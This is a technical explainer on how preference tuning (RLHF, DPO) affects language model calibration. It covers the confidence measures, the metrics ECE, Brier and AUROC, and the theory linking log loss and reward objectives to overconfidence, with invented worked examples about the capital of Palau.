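# Calibration of language models after preference tuning: output probabilities, stated confidence and internal signals

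## What calibration is and where a model's confidence can be read

Calibration is the match between how confident predictions are and how often they are right. If a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Likewise, about 70% of the answers to which a calibrated language model assigns 70% confidence are right. People and programs rely on calibration whenever they use a confidence threshold to decide which answers to accept and which to check.

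A language model trained only to predict text tends to meet this standard fairly well, but after further training on human preferences it usually does not. OpenAI's 2023 calibration plot for GPT-4 made this contrast widely known. It is less clear what the further training does to the model. It may damage whatever inside the model tracks its own reliability, or it may change only how the model expresses that information. Distinguishing the two takes some care, partly because "confidence" has at least five meanings in this literature, and confidence in one sense can change without changing in the others.

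### How a model gets its probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training methods below, gives the standard formulation. The probability of a text $x$ is a product of next-token probabilities, one factor for each token $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and so on:

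$$P_\theta(x) = P_\theta(x_1)\; P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1)\; P_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to minimise $-\log P_\theta(x)$, the sum of the negative logarithms of these factors, over a very large body of text. The loss on a token is close to zero if the model gave it a probability close to one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model with only this training is a base model.

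The network's last layer actually produces logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

Suppose we ask a model a multiple-choice question about the capital of Palau, an island state in the western Pacific, with the options (A) Koror, (B) Ngerulmud, (C) Majuro and (D) Palikir. The right answer is B, but Koror is a plausible mistake because it is the largest town and was the capital until 2006. Suppose the logits for the four letters are 2, 3, 0 and −1. (All model outputs for Palau here are invented.) Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, the softmax gives 26%, 70%, 3% and 1%. Doubling all four logits raises B to 88% but keeps the options in the same order. A model's probabilities can therefore become much more extreme without any change in how it ranks the options.

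Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It starts with a model that continues text but does not consistently answer questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and an internet gambling law. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains the model on example responses in question-and-answer form. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, and only the data differ.

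Preference tuning then trains the model toward responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay it out, the instruction-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. This is often a copy of the instruction-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

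$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Under this assumption a score gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. In the reinforcement learning stage the language model, now written $\pi_\theta$, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

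The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over responses has drifted from that of a reference model, normally the instruction-tuned one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Lambert points out that instruction tuning corrects the model token by token, whereas RLHF grades whole responses and also pushes the model away from bad ones.

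Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Given a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

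The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Many current recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a piece of code.

### Five readings on one question

Now put the Palau question without options, and suppose the model replies "Ngerulmud". How confident is it?

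Token-probability confidence is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. With lettered options this is easy to read off: it was the 70% on "B". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, favour that format because each answer is then a single token and the model has the alternatives in view. Without it, probability spreads over different wordings of the same answer, and a name may take several tokens. Say the model's vocabulary splits "Ngerulmud" into four pieces, with probabilities 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1. Their product is 0.54. Long answers pile up factors below one, so a common alternative is the geometric mean, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use:

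$$\bar{p} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_t$ the probability of its $t$-th token, given the question and the tokens already written. For "Ngerulmud" that comes to 0.86. These are the same tokens and the same model, and both numbers go by the name of token confidence in the literature, along with several others that *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists.

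Sampled-answer confidence avoids the problem of wording. The researcher puts the question ten times, letting the model draw its tokens at random according to their probabilities, and counts how many replies agree in meaning. Seven replies might be some version of "Ngerulmud" or "It's Ngerulmud", two "Koror" and one "Melekeok", which gives 70%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, make the grouping explicit with a function $B$ that assigns each possible reply $z$ to a class $k$. The probability of a class is the total over its members,

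$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p_\theta(z \mid x),$$

and the confidence is the probability of the largest class. In practice a second language model does the grouping, and its choices matter. Ngerulmud lies in the state of Melekeok, so a lenient grouper could count the tenth reply as agreement and report 80%.

To measure P(True), the researcher shows the model the question and the proposed answer "Ngerulmud", asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True", say 0.80. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also describes a variant for models whose probabilities are hidden, in which the researcher samples the verdict repeatedly and counts how often it is "True". Unlike token probability, P(True) is based on predicting a verdict on the answer rather than the answer itself, so a model might be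 quite likely to write "Koror" and still give it a low P(True).

Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own answer, such as "90%" or "almost certain". Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, ask for it either in the same response as the answer or in a second turn. Researchers have to convert phrases into numbers, and there is no single right way to do it. In one version, Tian and colleagues took the values from a survey of 123 people. In another, they used how often answers with each phrase were correct on a separate set of questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, spaced seven phrases evenly between 0 and 1. The model generates a stated "90%" like any other text. It might give the token "90" a probability of 0.4 and "95" a probability of 0.3, but neither probability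 is its confidence about Palau.

The last reading bypasses the output. A language model passes long lists of numbers, its activations, from layer to layer. The researcher records the activations $h$ at some fixed point for thousands of questions, notes which answers were right, and trains a small predictor on the pairs. The simplest is linear,

$$c = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

with weights $w$ and $b$ fitted to the data. Its output, perhaps 0.65 for Palau, is probe confidence. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) the point of reading is the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), short for "I know", is a near relative: a classifier on top of the model that they train to predict whether it will answer a given question correctly.

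Comparing probe confidence with the other four readings is slightly unfair, because a probe is fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, while the other readings, in their unadjusted form, come straight from the model. A probe also requires access to the network's internals. Users of commercial chatbots can often obtain only the stated confidence and repeated samples.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish confidence in a particular response from confidence that the model will answer the question correctly, since its answers vary between samples. If 70% of the model's answers about Palau's capital are correct, the ideal confidence for the question is 0.7, while the ideal confidence for a given response is 1 if it is "Ngerulmud" and 0 if it is "Koror". Yang and colleagues prove that the expected squared errors against these two targets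 differ by exactly the variance of correctness, here $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. P(True) and a number stated after the answer measure confidence in the response, but a probe on the question can only measure confidence for the question because the model has not yet responded.

### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

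$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test contains enough answers at exactly 73.2% to check this directly, so in practice one sorts answers into bins by confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, which can make a nearly empty bin look like a serious failure.

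Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Papers compute ECE in different ways. Guo and colleagues use equal-width bins, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Tian and colleagues square the gap inside each bin. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score the confidence in all four options of a multiple-choice question, while many others score only the model's top-ranked option. An ECE of 0.10 in one paper is therefore not necessarily worse than 0.08 in another.

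The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and constant confidence of 50% always scores 0.25.

Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible threshold. The area has a plainer meaning, which *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* states for patients and which carries over directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly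 chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so changing their values without changing their order leaves it the same but can change ECE greatly. According to the same medical paper, it is a misconception that one must sacrifice discrimination to gain calibration.

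An example with ten answers shows that a model can have one of the two properties without the other. Six of the answers are right and four are wrong, and three models assign different confidences to them.

| Answers | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 5–6 | right | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 7 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| 8–10 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
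| ECE | | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Model A gives 60% every time and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which of the ten answers to check. Tian and colleagues make the same point about a random guesser that always reports 50% on yes-or-no questions, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises ECE for this reason.

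Model B also has an ECE of zero, since four of its five answers at 80% are right and two of its five at 40%. But its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is $(12 + 5)/24 = 0.71$.

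Model C is badly overconfident, giving 85% confidence to answers that are all wrong, but it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Replacing the 95% it gives to right answers with 100%, and the 85% with 0%, would eliminate its calibration error. No similar relabeling would help Model A, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score combines the two properties. In its standard decomposition, it equals a reliability term (the squared calibration gap), minus a resolution term (how far the accuracy of each confidence group departs from the overall accuracy), plus the unavoidable uncertainty of the outcomes. For these ten answers the uncertainty is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Model A's reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its score is 0.24. Model B has a resolution of 0.04, which lowers its score to 0.20. Model C has the greatest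 possible resolution, 0.24, but its poor reliability adds 0.29, so it has the worst score of the three even though its confidence carries the most information. A worse Brier score after tuning therefore does not prove that the model's confidence has become less informative.

### The reporting explanation and the loss explanation

What a model writes can differ by design from what it represents as true. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should represent that the belief is common but should not assert it in half of its replies. Preference tuning is meant to make this kind of selection, so a tuned model's probability of writing an answer may no longer indicate how likely the answer is to be right.

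According to the reporting explanation, tuning leaves the model's information about its own reliability intact and changes only how the model expresses it. According to the loss explanation, tuning removes or distorts the information itself. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* presents the same two possibilities as rival scenarios for models trained to reason at length, and proposes a probe to decide between them.

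Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has. The superficial alignment hypothesis, from the 2023 paper *LIMA*, goes further and holds that post-training mostly teaches a format. If that were right, the reporting explanation would be the natural default. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong, and expects even the elicitation view to hold only for light post-training. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used about 147,000 hours of processor time, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and this share has been growing across the field. So the reporting explanation could be true of a lightly tuned chat model but not of a model after months of reinforcement learning.

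The two explanations make different predictions for the five readings.

| Reading | If only reporting changes | If information is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | ECE rises, AUROC stays near the base model's, and one fixed rescaling repairs most of the error | AUROC falls too, and no rescaling brings it back |
| Sampled answers | Agreement rises everywhere but remains higher where the answer is right | Replies agree about as much on wrong answers as on right ones |
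| P(True) | Right answers still score above wrong ones, even if all scores run high | Right and wrong answers score much alike |
| Stated confidence | Can be poor, and improves with a better prompt or a little training | Stays uninformative however one asks, until training supplies the information anew |
| Probe | Separates right from wrong as well as on the base model | Separates them less well than on the base model |

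A rise in the ECE of token probabilities, the most familiar symptom, appears in both columns, so it can't distinguish between them. Temperature scaling, the usual repair, divides all logits by one fitted number and is informative mainly through the miscalibration that remains afterwards. Poor discrimination in the sampled answers is also weaker evidence for loss than it looks. If tuning raises the probability of the model's most likely answer to 97% on one question and 99.9% on another, ten samples will most often be unanimous on both, so the count hides a difference that is still present in the logits. Stated confidence hides such differences more crudely when a model writes "95%" after nearly every answer.

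If a tuned model's P(True) or stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the base model's probabilities did, the tuned model must still have the information, whatever the other measurements show. A probe that separates them equally well is weaker evidence, because it may have learned which questions are hard for any model and nothing specific to this one, a concern that Kadavath and colleagues raise about P(IK). A probe that fails is inconclusive too, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Tuning also changes which questions the model gets right, so probes on the base and tuned models are, strictly speaking, predicting different things.

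## Why next-token training produces calibration and reward training need not

The loss that trains a base model depends only on the probability the model assigns to the next token, so any calibration it has is a by-product. Training on a reward can raise a model's accuracy without pushing its probabilities to match that accuracy. Part of this contrast is provable, and the rest depends on assumptions about what large networks learn easily.

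### Log loss and a point for each right answer

Take all the questions on which a model gives its top answer probability $c$, and let $a$ be the share of them on which that answer is right. With the other answers lumped together, the average log loss is

$$L(c) = -a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c),$$

which is lowest at $c = a$. A model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy has a loss of 0.696 per question (in natural-log units, or nats). Lowering its confidence to 60% would bring the loss down to 0.673. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another.

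Suppose training instead gives the model one point for each right answer, and there are only two possible answers. If the model's top answer is right with probability $a$ and the model picks it with probability $c$, it earns $ac + (1-a)(1-c)$ points on average. This average is linear in $c$. For $a = 0.6$, it rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as $c$ goes from 0 to 1, so the model does best by always giving its top answer. That answer then has a token probability of 100% but is still right only 60% of the time.

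This shows only that a perfect minimiser of log loss would be calibrated. No real network minimises the loss perfectly, and some image classifiers trained with the same loss are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how developers decide when to stop training. Language model developers stop before the loss on held-out text rises, while classifier developers track the error rate and often continue as the held-out loss gets worse. Even so, a language model's loss stays well above the lowest possible value, and it isn't obvious why miscalibration shouldn't account for some of the excess.

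### The argument from easy adjustments

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration error is an unusually easy kind of loss to remove, so pretraining should remove it. For example, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its top answer whenever that probability is 70%.

To make this exact, they group replies by meaning, as for sampled-answer confidence, and define a family of adjustments. Each adjustment is a function $\tau$ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every confidence level. It multiplies the probability of every reply $z$ in the model's top class by $e^{\tau(c)}$, and then rescales so that the probabilities again sum to one:

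$$\tilde p(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{\tau(c)\,\mathbb{1}[z \,\in\, \text{top class}]}.$$

A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment in the family lowers its expected loss on the questions of interest. Their Theorem 7 states that a model's sampled-answer confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when the model is locally loss-optimal.

A short calculation for a single confidence level shows why. Write $t$ for $\tau(c)$. The adjustment changes the expected loss by

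$$\Delta(t) = \log\big(1 - c + c\,e^{t}\big) - a\,t .$$

At $t = 0$ the slope of this curve is $c - a$. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small change in $t$ in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no other $t$ gives a lower loss. With $c = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, the best choice is $t = -0.44$. This multiplies the top class's probability by 0.643 before rescaling, which reduces the confidence to 60% and lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per question, the difference between 0.696 and 0.673 above. A more general version of the theorem covers approximately calibrated models and any proper loss.

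The theorem concerns whole replies, but a language model writes one token at a time. To tone down "Ngerulmud" as an answer to the Palau question, it has to start with the first token, before it has settled whether to write "Ngerulmud" or "The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud". For a given prefix, the adjusted probability of the next token $z_i$ works out as

$$\tilde p(z_i \mid z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid z_{<i})\,\big[\,1 + (e^{t} - 1)\,g_i\,\big],$$

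where $g_i$ is the probability that the reply will end in the top class, given everything up to and including $z_i$.

Suppose the model is 70% confident in Ngerulmud overall. A reply that opens with "Ng" always gives that answer, one that opens with "Kor" never does, and one that opens with "The" does 70% of the time. With $t = -0.44$ and after rescaling, the probability of "Ng" falls by 14%, that of "Kor" rises by a third, and that of "The" doesn't change. In replies that begin with "The", the correction comes later, when the model reaches the name. The model can make these corrections without the right answer, as long as it can predict which answer its own reply will give.

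Theorem 10 shows that if the values $g_i$ are available, a small circuit of fixed depth on top of the network can carry out the adjustment. This establishes that a network can represent the adjustment, but doesn't settle whether gradient descent would find it. Some steps in the full argument are stronger than others.

| Link in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality for these adjustments | Proved (Theorem 7) |
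| A network that can predict the class of its own reply can represent the adjustments cheaply | Proved (Theorem 10) |
| Adjustments that are cheap to represent are easy to learn | Conjectured |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment unused | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker relative |
| It is enough to predict the answer distribution from the question alone, before the first token | Simplification for testing |

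The argument depends mostly on the assumption that no simple correction would improve the pretrained model's predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues find this plausible because a model can satisfy it while being far from the best possible predictor. Błasiok and colleagues (2024) proved a related but weaker result: if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks produces a model that none of those adjustments would improve.

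The last row of the table gives a way to measure "easy to learn" independently of calibration. One can train a small adapter, a limited set of extra weights, to output the model's own distribution over answers from the question alone, and measure how well it succeeds. This requires no answer key. Without an independent measure, the theory could be impossible to refute, because any miscalibrated base model could be counted as a hard case.

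The mechanism applies to the model's confidence in its top answer but not to the probabilities of all answers at once, because calibrating all of them would require a family of adjustments too large to learn. It also applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The mechanism concerns the probabilities of replies, so it doesn't explain whether a number such as "80%" in a reply would be accurate.

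### Predictions for tuning and for reasoning

The theory predicts that base models that answer directly will be calibrated, whatever their size and whether they reply with one word or a full sentence. Lettered options are the simplest case because the confidence is a next-token probability, which the model already computes.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, should break the mechanism. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually cannot predict its final answer before doing the work, so at the first token it cannot tell which openings to make more or less likely. The theory does not predict whether this will cause overconfidence or underconfidence. The failure affects confidence measured by agreement between answers when the model reasons afresh each time, but not the token probability of an answer that follows a finished chain of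 reasoning, because that is an ordinary next-token prediction.

Instruction tuning keeps the log loss, so the mechanism can still operate. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) study the probability that two independent samples from a model coincide, which is closely related to sampled-answer confidence. They prove that this probability differs from its value in the target distribution by at most the square root of the KL divergence from target to model, so a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a gap of at most 0.1. With limited data, the model's samples can end up too alike or too varied, but log loss has no built-in bias toward either.

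The target, however, is the distribution of the fine-tuning data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a model that mixes an old behaviour, with weight $w$, and a new one, with weight $1-w$. If the two never produce the same output and training uses only new examples, the log loss contains a term $-\log(1-w)$. This term grows with $w$, so training drives $w$ to zero however well the model had learned the old behaviour. Instruction tuning on a narrow set of examples can therefore fit those examples well and still disturb probabilities elsewhere.

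The link between loss and calibration disappears with RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, because Theorem 7 applies only to proper losses and none of these methods minimises one over the model's answers. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore have no reason to expect calibration after such training, although their theory does not rule it out. Their more than 650 evaluations of base and tuned models mostly agree with the theory's predictions. But losing this link does not explain why a model would become overconfident in particular. Explaining that requires looking at what reward training optimises.

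### The distribution that reward training aims at

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that when a model is trained on reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over several if they tie. Better exploration or a more accurate reward would not change this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes this collapse to the objective itself, for reinforcement learning in general.

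RLHF therefore includes the penalty on divergence from the reference model, and with it the optimum becomes a full distribution. For a fixed prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

For any policy $\pi$, writing out the divergence from $\pi^*$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\, r(y) + \log Z .$$

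Multiply by $\beta$ and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\, r(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The left side is the RLHF objective. On the right, $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence from $\pi^*$ is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It is the reference probability times the exponential of reward over $\beta$, normalised. DPO builds on the same formula. For simplicity, the examples below use a base model as the reference.

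Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. If $e^{r/\beta}$ measured how strongly new evidence favours each answer being true, $\pi^*$ would be a correct posterior, and it would be calibrated if the prior was. But nothing in RLHF ensures that $e^{r/\beta}$ measures this. The reward model predicts which response people will prefer, and $\beta$ is a setting whose numerical value has no transparent meaning, as Dymetman (2026) observes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

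Even a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right does not preserve calibration. Suppose a model cannot distinguish the difficulty of a large group of questions. On each it has three candidate answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and it is calibrated, so the candidates are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Training gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since the model has to treat all these questions alike, the optimum depends on each candidate's average reward, which is 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal probabilities are proportional to $0.6\,e^{6}$, $0.3\,e^{3}$ and $0.1\,e^{1}$, or about 97%, 2% and 0.1%. The model becomes more accurate because it now nearly always gives its best guess instead of sampling among three, but it assigns that guess a probability of 97% when it is still right only 60% of the time. To keep that probability at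 60%, the reward would have to be a proper scoring rule for the model's confidence.

### Typicality bias and the power of 2.5

A reward that comes from human preferences can sharpen a model by another route. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar text for its own sake. They draw on findings in psychology, for instance that people tend to judge easily processed statements to be truer and better. Since a base model gives high probability to typical text, they use its log probability as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

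$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the response, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise that is the same for every response to a prompt. In the formula for the optimum, the middle term turns into a power, because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The result is

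$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

In Bayesian terms, this counts the prior $\gamma$ times instead of once. Any positive bias makes $\gamma$ larger than 1, so the optimum is sharper than it would be under the true reward alone.

Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They used 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. In these pairs, the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with the probabilities of Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those of GLM 4.5 Base, each with a margin of 0.07.

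That is good evidence that raters' preferences correlate with base-model probability beyond what correctness explains, but weaker evidence of a bias. Equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, which raters have good reason to value, and clear text may also be more probable under the base model. The estimate also uses the average log probability per token, so one cannot use 0.57 directly in a formula for whole responses.

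To see what the power does, go back to Palau with three lettered options. A base model gives Ngerulmud 0.6, Koror 0.3 and Melekeok 0.1. The raters cannot tell which is right, so $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is equal for all three, and suppose $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Then $\gamma = 2.5$, and

$$0.6^{2.5} = 0.279, \qquad 0.3^{2.5} = 0.049, \qquad 0.1^{2.5} = 0.003.$$

Dividing by their sum, 0.331, gives about 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. If answers like Ngerulmud are right 60% of the time, the tuned model is overconfident by 24 percentage points, even though tuning added no information about the options and did not change their ranking.

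Temperature scaling with $T = 2.5$ reverses this exactly. Dividing the logits by 2.5 is the same as raising the probabilities to the power $1/2.5 = 0.4$ and normalising, which brings back 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the same exponent applied to every question, one fitted temperature would correct the model's probabilities on all of them.

Even in this benign case, where one temperature restores the original probabilities, AUROC can shift a little after tuning, so a small shift does not show that information was lost. Raising probabilities to a power keeps the order of the options within a question, but with three or more options it can change the order of confidences between questions. For example, a question with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 starts with a higher top confidence than one with 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. Raising the probabilities to the power of 2.5 and renormalizing leaves the first question's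 top confidence at 0.5 but raises the second's to 0.63.

For longer answers the repair is no longer exact, because the formula raises the probability of a whole response to a power, while temperature scaling acts on each token separately. Suppose a base model answers "Koror" with probability 0.4, always in the same words, and "Ngerulmud" with probability 0.6, spread evenly over three wordings that start with the same token. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives 0.16 for Koror and $3 \times 0.04 = 0.12$ for Ngerulmud, or 57% and 43% after normalising. Koror is now the more likely answer only because its probability was not split between wordings. Applying $T = 2$ to every token then lowers Koror to 54%, still well above the original 40%.

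### A reward that favours one option

The reward can also favour a particular answer. For instance, raters may prefer Koror because they remember it as the former capital. If the reward multiplies Koror's probability by 6 relative to the other two options, the unnormalised values are 0.6, 1.8 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 2.5, gives an optimum of 0.24 for Ngerulmud, 0.72 for Koror and 0.04 for Melekeok.

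Changing the temperature can't undo this, because any positive $T$ keeps Koror on top, and a high temperature can only push all three probabilities towards one third. Restoring 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 requires a correction to Koror alone.

When $\beta$ is small, a slight preference among raters can cause such a reversal. A factor of 6 requires a reward gap of $\beta \log 6$, which is 0.18 for $\beta = 0.1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap corresponds to raters choosing Koror over Ngerulmud 54% of the time.

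Whether the change harms calibration depends on what the raters know, because the formula gives the same result whether or not they are right. If the favoured option is right 72% of the time on questions of this sort, the raters' preference contained real information, and the tuned model is both more accurate and well calibrated. If the base model's probabilities were correct, the tuned model assigns 72% probability to answers that are right 30% of the time.

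Anyone with access to both models can still measure a distortion that temperature cannot remove, by dividing the tuned probabilities by the reference probabilities. At the optimum, this ratio is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so it reveals the factor of 6. The tuned model's outputs alone don't show whether Koror is likely because the reward boosted it or because it already had a high probability before tuning.

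### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it preference collapse when a tuned model almost entirely disregards minority preferences. For example, if 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer another, the first has a slightly higher reward, and a policy that maximises reward without a penalty gives that response every time.

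With the penalty the change is more gradual. Compare two responses and let $\beta = 1$. The formula for the optimum then multiplies odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \times \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} .$$

If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ probabilities in the ratio 80 to 20, and raters prefer $y_1$ by 60 to 40, the tuned model's odds for $y_1$ are $4 \times 1.5 = 6$. It therefore gives $y_1$ 86% of the probability that the two share. The tuned model would match the raters' 60% only if the reference model gave both responses equal probability. When the reference model is already lopsided, the tuned model can collapse onto one response. If the reference ratio is 99 to 1 for $y_1$, then $y_1$ keeps 98.5% even when raters prefer $y_2$ by 60 to 40. This happens even with a reward model that reproduces human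 preferences perfectly.

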